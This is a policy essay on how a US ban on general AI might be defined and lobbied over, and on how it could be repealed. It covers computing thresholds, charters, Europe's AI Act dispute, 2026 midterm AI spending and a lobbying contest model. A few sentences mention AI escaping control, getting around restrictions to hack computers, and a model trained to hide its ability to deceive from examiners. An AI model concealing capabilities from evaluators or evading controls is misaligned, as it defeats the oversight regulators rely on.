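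Training operations are easier to count. For most language models, the total is about six times the number of adjustable values multiplied by the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion values and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under a limit of 10^25. Doubling the model's size would put it over. A protein model usually needs far less. A legal tool that only looked up court cases would be over the limit if it ran on a rented frontier model, but under it if the company had trained its own small model.

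A developer can stay below a limit on training computation by training a small model on a larger one's answers, or by letting a model work longer on each question after training. The limit also weakens as methods improve. If the operations needed for a given ability halved every eight months, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 in about 27 months. Aguirre would cap the computing power that companies use to run AI as well as to train it. That deals with models working longer on each question, but officials would still have to keep lowering the caps as methods improved.

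Every lab would want the limit set just above its own models. The limits in the US bills already differ by a factor of ten. The Sanders bill uses 10^25 operations, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a Senate bill that would set up federal testing of advanced systems, uses 10^26, according to the bill-tracking site Congress Docket. A company whose best model took 3 × 10^25 operations would be over the first limit and well under the second.

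An autonomy test is based on how long a system can work, and what it can do, without a person's approval. The 2025 bill includes autonomy in its definition of superintelligence. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* describes the systems that would get the closest attention as able to operate alone for long periods, match or exceed people in most domains, and perhaps modify themselves to escape control.

Approval can be a formality. If an agent takes 600 actions an hour, a person who approves each one has six seconds to do it and probably reads very little. Customers could also write a short program that clicks "approve" for them. Makers of coding agents would ask lawmakers to accept one approval of the finished program. If the law required approval of every action, a narrow-tool firm whose customers already check every step would lose nothing, but its competitors might lose a lot.

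The remaining approach is to classify a product by the purpose its maker sells it for, as rules on medical devices often do. Officials can check this from advertisements and contracts, but a company can evade the rule by changing the label. It is a poor way to ban general AI, because a system that could escape human control could do so whether its maker sold it for drafting letters or for running a business. Labs would like it anyway, since most of the legal duties would fall on the hospitals and law firms that use the labs' models for particular tasks.

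The table shows the results of applying simple versions of these tests to four products. The chat assistant, the coding agent and the legal-research tool are assumed to use the same frontier model, which took more than 10^25 operations to train.

| Product | Capability: better than average adults at most mental tasks | Computing: over 10^25 training operations | Autonomy: works for hours without approval | Intended use: sold for any task |
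|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein model | Tool | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| Chat assistant | Probably general AI | General AI | Tool | General AI |
| Coding agent | Depends on whether examiners test the product or the model | General AI | General AI | Tool |
| Legal-research tool | Depends on whether examiners test the product or the model | General AI | Tool | Tool |

The legal-software company has reason to favour a test of autonomy or intended use, and as much reason as any lab to worry about a limit on computing. A company that sells only coding agents has reason to favour a test of intended use. None of these tests would protect both products of a frontier lab that sells the assistant and the agent, so the lab would probably ask for higher limits or for exemptions.

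Aguirre's definition requires high autonomy, generality and intelligence together, so more products would remain legal. His table lists advanced coding assistants as tool AI, along with agents that are competent but narrow and controllable. Firms would argue over whether a coding agent counts as "narrow", since it can do almost any job that a program can do.

### What the Sanders bill covers

The summary that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September 2026 covered systems that "match or exceed" human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and systems that could easily be modified to do so. The bill they introduced on 23 September sets a higher threshold. Stan reports from its text that a system must outperform people in most domains or tasks. Both versions also cover AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, whatever its general abilities.

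Suppose a model equals people at 600 of 1,000 tasks, beats them at 300 and does worse at 100. The summary's definition would almost certainly cover this model because it matches or exceeds people at 900 tasks, but the introduced definition would not, because it beats them at only 300. A lab with such a model would have paid a great deal for the change. But the summary may be a loose paraphrase of an early draft, and the difference between the two documents is not evidence that a company asked for the change.

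For products now on sale, the bill's list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics" may matter more than its main definition. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Schlangen, 2026), an opinion piece in the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes the introduced text. The bill defines a precursor characteristic as any that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. It would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that showed even one of them, including inside a company. This supports Roll Call's report that the bill bans systems that can deceive people or modify themselves. Stan's description of self-modification as something to watch for came from a summary of the bill.

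The first characteristic on the list is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Schlangen notes that the sponsors' press release describes today's models as automating research and getting around restrictions to hack into computers, and the list includes that second ability too. By that account, the bill would already prohibit the frontier labs' main products. Ganglani reassures people who build applications on other companies' models that they are not the target. Even if they are not, a legal-software company that deploys a prohibited model would break the same rule as the lab that made it, and the word "fund" could cover its investors.

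A narrow tool could also be covered, because another precursor is the ability to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A model that designs proteins might help someone design a toxin, even if it couldn't write a sentence. The protein model that passed every test in the table could then be illegal under a law against superintelligence. Its maker would presumably ask for an exemption for medical research, even if it fully shared campaigners' fears.

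Companies can also use a list of prohibited features to work out what to remove. The US assault weapons ban of 1994 prohibited some rifles by name and others by features such as a bayonet mount, and manufacturers went on selling similar rifles without those features. The ability to deceive is harder to remove than a bayonet mount, but a developer could train a model to hide it from examiners, which would be worse than having no list.

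### A narrower ban on self-improvement

Casar told a podcast in November that he wanted a "skinny bill" in the next Congress against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. He thought some Republicans might support it. Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans a Human Control Over AI Act that would prohibit self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist.

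This definition would suit most firms that sell narrow tools. A program that reads X-rays or finds court cases can't design a better AI system, so its maker would comply without doing anything. Makers of coding agents would be less comfortable, because people write AI systems in code.

Recursive self-improvement is hard to define. Schlangen points out that the Sanders bill uses the term once and doesn't define it. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is. Anthropic said in May that its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company added to its software. If engineers choose the experiments and Claude writes the code, one could say either that Claude is improving itself or that Anthropic is improving Claude with a good tool. Ganglani adds that an automatic search for the best training settings, a routine technique, is a weak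 form of self-improvement.

Officials would also need evidence that mostly belongs to the companies. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic's models had recently improved about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and that AI assistance caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic commissioned the report and, according to Salvaggio, redacted the evidence that METR found most useful, saying that other companies might copy its techniques. That reason is plausible, but a company could also use it to withhold evidence that a regulator needs to decide whether AI "greatly" accelerates research.

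### Europe's dispute over general-purpose models

European companies disputed a similar legal boundary in 2023. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, based duties mainly on how AI was used. Software for choosing job applicants would have faced strict rules, regardless of who had built the model inside it. After ChatGPT became popular, the European Parliament voted in June 2023 to add duties for foundation models, which developers train on broad data and other companies adapt.

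Two start-ups that built foundation models, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, argued against the new duties. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wanted the law to regulate products instead of the models underneath. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who owned shares in Mistral, advised the company. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy jointly proposed to leave foundation models to codes of conduct, arguing that the law should regulate uses of AI and not the technology itself.

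There was a respectable case for exempting model developers. Mistral and Aleph Alpha were much smaller than their American competitors, and paperwork that was a minor burden for Google might have held them back. But if the developer of a faulty model had no duties, more of the burden would fall on the hospital or small software company that used it, which couldn't inspect how it was trained. American companies also preferred rules based on use, as OpenAI's comments on GPT-3 had shown, so an argument about protecting European start-ups would have helped Google as well.

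The final Act, agreed in December 2023, sets binding duties for all general-purpose models, with some exemptions for open-source ones. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk", and requires the developer of such a model to test for serious dangers and report incidents. Companies can keep contesting this threshold after the law has passed, because a developer can argue that its model is an exception and the Commission can change the threshold.

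Mistral's published models were well below the limit at the time, so the heaviest duties did not apply to them. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed members of the European Parliament who had heard Mistral described as Europe's independent alternative. That July Mistral released a larger model, and outside researchers estimated that its training exceeded the limit of 10^25 operations.

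There is good evidence of what the two companies wanted and of how closely their governments' position matched it. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the evidence shows intent and action but leaves open how much the lobbying changed the law. The companies did not get rid of the duties, and the French and German governments had their own reasons to want a domestic AI industry.

### Charters and fixed costs

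The Sanders bill would require companies to obtain a federal charter, submit plans before developing an advanced system, and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call.

Like other fixed costs, the cost of a charter would burden small companies most. If it were $4 million a year, a company with a 20% profit margin would need $20 million in sales to cover it. Waiting for officials to review a product also costs money, and a start-up with only one product would have no sales in the meantime, while a lab with ten could keep selling the other nine.

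The charter applies only above 10^25 operations, but as computing gets cheaper, that limit could keep out companies that nobody had in mind when Congress chose it. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training a model at the limit would then take about 7 million chip-hours and cost $14 million, and the charter would add a large but bearable amount. If the price of computing halved every two years, the same training would cost $3.5 million after four years, less than the charter.

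A charter requirement would protect the labs that already had a charter from new competitors. Narrow-tool firms that train small models would not get this protection, because they would not need a charter. Tool firms that rent a lab's model might be worse off, because they would have fewer suppliers to choose from and might pay more.

Some tool firms could need approval themselves. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (ETO AGORA, 2025) treats a company as a developer if it "substantially modifies" an advanced system. A legal-software company that retrains a frontier model on court decisions might qualify. A related bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn would bar developers from deploying an advanced system until they had met the requirements of a federal testing programme, according to her office. The interpretation of "substantially" could therefore decide whether hundreds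 of small companies faced the same process as OpenAI. Those companies would have good reason to lobby for a narrow reading, while a large competitor that could afford the process would have a reason to lobby for a broad one.

Charters could still be a good idea, because inspectors can watch ten companies more closely than a thousand. If general AI is as dangerous as the sponsors think, high costs for new developers may be justified. Congress could lower those costs by paying for the tests itself or by setting deadlines for officials to answer. If an established lab supported charters but opposed both of these measures, it would be hard to believe its stated reasons.

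### Drawing a line where none exists in nature

Some critics think there is no scientific way to separate general AI from narrow AI. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* disputes the usual picture of a single scale that rises from narrow AI through human level to superintelligence. Human abilities are uneven too. Almost anyone can cross a crowded room, which is hard for a robot, but almost nobody can play chess as well as a cheap program. If a system is far above people at some tasks and far below them at others, there may be no correct answer to whether it has reached human level, and the result will depend on who picks the tasks.

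The objection is strong against a law that relies on one general comparison with people, but weaker against drawing a line at all. No scientific fact makes 70 miles an hour safe and 71 dangerous, but speed limits still reduce deaths. Supporters of a ban can accept that their line is partly arbitrary and defend it as a cautious choice. The draft treaty reflects this caution in its question about how governments should respond even if the chance of human extinction were "only" 10%. On that reasoning, a definition that wrongly bans some useful products does much less harm than one that lets a dangerous system through.

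Aguirre proposes several legal thresholds, with the strictest duties for the most capable systems and lighter ones for weaker or more specialised products. If a product were misclassified, its maker would then usually face some paperwork instead of losing its business, so it would have less reason to fight over the definition. But companies would also have more thresholds to lobby over, and small companies would have to work out which rules applied to them.

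A vague definition of general AI matters more in a criminal law than in one that directs research. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from Rep. Sherman's office, separates AI as a tool in human hands from AI that becomes a "creature" with its own objectives. That distinction may be precise enough for deciding what scientists should study, but it would not be for the Sanders bill, which carries prison terms of up to 20 years and, according to Schlangen, covers reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. The AI researcher Gary Marcus supports a new agency and possibly a pause of several years, but *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026) argues that the September proposal for a permanent ban by one country goes too far.

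A cautious definition, covering protein models and legal tools as well as general agents, would probably produce the most requests for exemptions from product makers, and many of them would be reasonable. Officials would then decide on each product separately, relying mostly on evidence from the company that sells it.

Legislators could limit this by keeping control of the definition. Under the 2025 Senate bill, the Energy Department could replace the 10^26 limit only with Congress's approval. A company would need a public vote in Congress to change the limit, which is harder to get than a favourable ruling from an official. But Congress is slow, and if it took three years to approve a lower limit, developers could spend that time building more capable systems under the old one.

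## Who would press to lift a ban

However carefully Congress wrote a ban on general AI, tool firms that hoped to keep it would face opposition from frontier labs and their investors, the companies that supply chips and data centres, and perhaps defence officials, scientists, patients and former customers. Several of these opponents are richer than any tool firm, but they would want repeal for different reasons, and some might not fight for it.

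### What each group has at stake

American companies earned about $41 billion from AI in 2025, and by some measures more than $100 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Campaign Legal Center. Companies would still earn some of that under a ban, but investors in the labs are counting on much larger profits from general AI. There are only a few frontier labs, so they can organise easily, and they already have lobbyists and political funds.

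The labs' leaders might still disagree about repeal. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), Senator Sanders's U.S. Senate bill to stop the construction of AI data centres, cites two of them in support of a pause. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support one if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too. Amodei said that, on a similar condition, he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down. An executive who meant this might defend a worldwide ban but lobby to repeal one that applied only in the United States.

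Chip makers and data-centre builders are already losing local fights. In November 2026 voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs warned investors the next morning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of planned growth in American data-centre capacity. Sanders's bill would also stop exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, so Nvidia couldn't replace its lost American sales there. Owners of existing data centres might care less about repeal than builders would. They couldn't upgrade, but nobody could build a competing centre, and they could probably raise their prices.

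Defence officials would worry that a rival state might develop general AI first. They can't donate company money or run advertisements, but legislators trust them and give them private hearings. Politicians already use the same argument. Leicht writes in *Press Play To Continue*, an essay against pausing AI, that moderate Democrats such as Senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked the data-centre bill within hours, with phrases such as "China First". Defence officials could also end up supporting the ban, because an uncontrollable system would threaten the armed forces too.

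Scientists and patients may have the most to gain from lifting a ban, but how much is unclear because nobody knows which cures general AI would find. Neither group has played much visible part in the debate over AI bans. Patients can be powerful campaigners once they know what they are missing. In 1988, the AIDS activists of ACT UP protested outside the Food and Drug Administration to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency later created quicker routes to approval. If general AI discovered a treatment abroad, patients' groups could make a similarly specific demand.

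No ban has yet taken a general agent away from its users, so we don't know whether they would fight to get it back. The labs could contact users directly, as Uber did when cities tried to limit it. But some users might welcome restrictions. In a Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center, 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area, and many of those people presumably use AI.

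### What AI money did in the 2026 elections

The American midterm elections provide the best evidence of how well these groups can fight. Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million by 6 November. Committees that want light regulation spent $27.9 million of this, and their opponents $44.4 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) uses a different tracker and gives a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Both totals are far below the $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to political groups. One reason is that the largest network, Leading the Future, finished with just over $20 million unspent. Another is that Anthropic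 gave millions to a non-profit on condition that none of it went to elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

| Network | Main donors | Aim | General-election result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million | Light national rules that override state laws | Lost the three competitive races it chose; won mostly in safe seats |
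| Public First | Amodei and Anthropic researchers | Binding safety rules for frontier labs | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Make money from the AI industry a liability | Every candidate they opposed lost |

The most expensive fight was a June primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

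Leading the Future then became more cautious. Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

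The industry's opponents can't take all the credit for the election results. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and most of the candidates that Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed were Republicans. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more named other issues, including corruption and the cost of living. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) therefore describes AI's effect on the congressional results as unclear.

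Win rates are a poor measure of influence because a committee can raise its rate by giving to candidates who are sure to win. Fairshake, a network funded by the cryptocurrency industry, advertised 86 wins in 93 races. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

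The $44.4 million also should not be counted as money for a ban. Public First's donors want rules for frontier labs, and many of them work at one. In a vote on repealing a ban, some of them would probably join their rivals at OpenAI in supporting repeal. The unions and Democratic donors behind the other two committees would be more likely to defend the ban.

### A simple model of the fight

Economists often model lobbying as a contest in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of the spending. Tullock proposed the basic version in 1980. If tool firms spend x and their opponents spend y, a ban on general AI stays in place with probability x/(x + y).

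Suppose keeping the ban is worth $2 billion to the tool firms and repealing it is worth $6 billion to their opponents. Each side keeps spending until another dollar would add only a dollar to its expected gain. In billions, this means that

2y/(x + y)² = 1 for the tool firms, and 6x/(x + y)² = 1 for their opponents.

Together these give y = 3x. The tool firms spend $0.375 billion, their opponents spend $1.125 billion, and the ban survives with probability 2/8, or 25%. When each side acts as one, its chance of winning always equals its share of the combined stakes.

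A long ban could reverse the odds by shrinking the labs' general-AI business. If repeal were then worth only $1 billion to the ban's opponents, the ban would have a 2/3 chance of surviving, even if it were worth no more to the tool firms than before. But repeal could also become more valuable over time, especially if a foreign company started making large profits from general AI.

The model assumes that only money matters, that a dollar buys both sides the same influence, that each side knows what the other has at stake, and that they compete only once. It also assumes that each side acts as one, but tool firms may free-ride on each other's lobbying. If twenty firms would each gain $0.1 billion from the ban and each decided alone how much to spend, together they would spend only as much as a single firm with $0.1 billion at stake.

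| Tool firms | Opponents | Chance the ban survives |
|---|---|---|
| United, with 2 at stake | United, with 6 at stake | 25% |
| United, with 2 at stake | United, with 1 at stake | 67% |
| Twenty separate firms, 0.1 each | United, with 6 at stake | 2% |
| Twenty separate firms, 0.1 each | United, with 1 at stake | 9% |
| One firm with 1 at stake; the rest pay nothing | United, with 1 at stake | 50% |
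| United, with 2 at stake | Three separate labs, 2 each | 50% |

Whether firms cooperate can therefore matter more than how much they have at stake. A trade association that collected compulsory fees from tool firms could raise the ban's chance of surviving from 9% to 67% against the weakened opponents. Free riding hurts the labs too, but less, because each has a large stake.

The 2026 elections are a rough check on the assumption that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the spending. If that were true, at least half of the money in two-candidate races should, on average, go to winners. Where one side spends three-quarters of the money, the expected share is 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4, or 62.5%. PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026) found that 44% of the $3.2 billion in outside spending on the general election went to winners. One committee spent $181.9 million on a single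 race and lost.

The side with more outside money still won 230 of 332 two-candidate races, or 69%. That probably overstates the effect of money, because donors prefer to support likely winners. The low figure of 44% may be unusual, since voters turned against one party almost everywhere. Money might matter more in a dispute over the wording of a licence, which few voters follow, than in an election. But tool firms and labs would be unwise to assume that the larger budget wins, particularly if voters resent where the money comes from.

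### What happens if Congress does nothing

In the model, keeping a ban is as easy as repealing it, which is rarely true. Under Sanders's data-centre bill, companies could not build or upgrade AI data centres until Congress had passed one or more laws that require government approval of AI products before release, give workers a share of the economic gains, and prevent new data centres from raising electricity bills or worsening climate change. One of these laws would also have to include a provision that "expressly terminates the moratorium". If Congress failed to agree on any one of these requirements, the moratorium would continue.

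The conditions wouldn't legally bind a later Congress, which could ignore them and end the moratorium with a one-sentence law. They would still help the moratorium's defenders politically, because the defenders could ask why legislators were lifting it before protecting workers.

A bill to end the moratorium would have to pass the House and the Senate and get the president's signature. Most bills need 60 votes to advance in the Senate, so 41 senators could keep the moratorium in force. A president who supported the moratorium could veto the repeal, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The same obstacles now protect the labs from a ban. Franzen (2026) notes in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that Democrats won both chambers but President Trump has two years left in office. Hashim thought Democrats might have 56 Senate seats, four short of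 the 60 votes needed.

The contest model gives a rough estimate of how much this matters for a ban on general AI. Suppose a new law must win three separate contests, in the House, in the Senate and with the president, and each side has the same chance in each as before. Opponents with a 3/4 chance in each contest would win all three with probability 27/64, or 42%.

| Legal default | Ban survives if opponents have 6 at stake | Ban survives if opponents have 1 at stake |
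|---|---|---|
| One contest decides | 25% | 67% |
| Ban continues unless a new law ends it | 58% | 96% |
| Ban expires unless a new law renews it | 2% | 30% |

The gap between the last two rows comes entirely from the default. The real gap would probably be smaller, because a lobby that persuades the House will usually have an easier time in the Senate. Still, the gap suggests that tool firms would care a great deal about an expiry date, and that a legislator worried about their influence should look at the expiry clause before looking at their donations.

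Opponents of a permanent ban can also try again to lift it in each new Congress, so its defenders have to win every time. A ban with a 58% chance of surviving one attempt has only a 19% chance of surviving three. A ban with a 96% chance of surviving each attempt would probably last through ten.

Opponents could also weaken a ban without repealing it. Congress must pass new spending laws every year, and it can use them to forbid officials from enforcing an older law. Since 2014 it has barred the Justice Department from spending money to interfere with state medical marijuana laws, although marijuana is still illegal under federal law. A similar clause could stop officials from enforcing a ban on general AI while it remained law. Some restrictions also end without a legislature acting. A court legalised margarine in Canada, the FCC repealed its own cable rules, and Uber got around New York's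 limit on taxis.

### Can a coalition for a pause hold together?

Leicht, who works on international AI policy, thinks coalitions for a pause are unstable. They combine safety campaigners, who fear catastrophe, with people who worry about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies. Several of these other groups have more members and bigger lobbies than the safety campaigners. He expects the safety campaigners to lose when legislators bargain over the details. The result might be, for example, a pause without export controls, or limits on releasing AI but none on developing it inside a company.

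He also thinks the support comes from the wrong part of Congress. Sanders and the Republican senator Josh Hawley have agreed before, such as on capping credit-card interest, and little came of it. Moderates dislike ideas that come from both extremes, and they can show they are friendly to business by condemning a pause. Politicians who want a victory before the presidential primaries would probably pass a domestic ban first and leave the international treaty for later. Chips, money and researchers could then move abroad, where American voters have no say. Leicht would rather start with transparency rules and independent audits, and add narrower restrictions as officials learn what is needed.

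A supporter of a ban could answer that Sanders's bill already includes export controls. Leicht considers these inadequate because other countries could build their own supply chains. He is probably right over decades, but over five years the controls might delay foreign developers enough for diplomats to negotiate. Politics has also changed since Leicht wrote, shortly after Sanders introduced the bill in March. Hashim now thinks Congress could consider data-centre moratoria, and expects a law early next year that mandates testing of the most powerful models. But the proposed superintelligence ban has so far come from the left. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) describes the ban's sponsors as progressives who want presidential candidates to take it up.

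The better reply uses Leicht's own observation that the same mix of groups successfully fought a federal override of state AI laws, because people with different goals can easily unite to stop a bill. Supporters of a ban have to agree on a text to pass it, but afterwards they only have to agree that repeal is bad. They might therefore be able to protect a poor law even if they were too divided to write a good one.

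Opponents would try to split the ban's supporters by offering each group what it most wants. Unions might accept repeal in return for guarantees about jobs, and environmental groups might accept it in return for clean electricity. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a dispute among safety campaigners over whether to persuade developers to stop or to help the most responsible ones stay ahead. Campaigners who favour the second approach could accept an exemption for a lab they trust.

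Tool firms would be harder to win over, because they want the ban to keep out a competitor. The labs could offer them shares in general AI or early access to it, but a firm that expected to lose its customers would want a lot in return. If the other groups settled, tool firms could become a larger part of the coalition by staying in it. Safety campaigners who still thought general AI was dangerous would then depend on them more for money and votes in Congress, even if the firms had never tried to take over the campaign.
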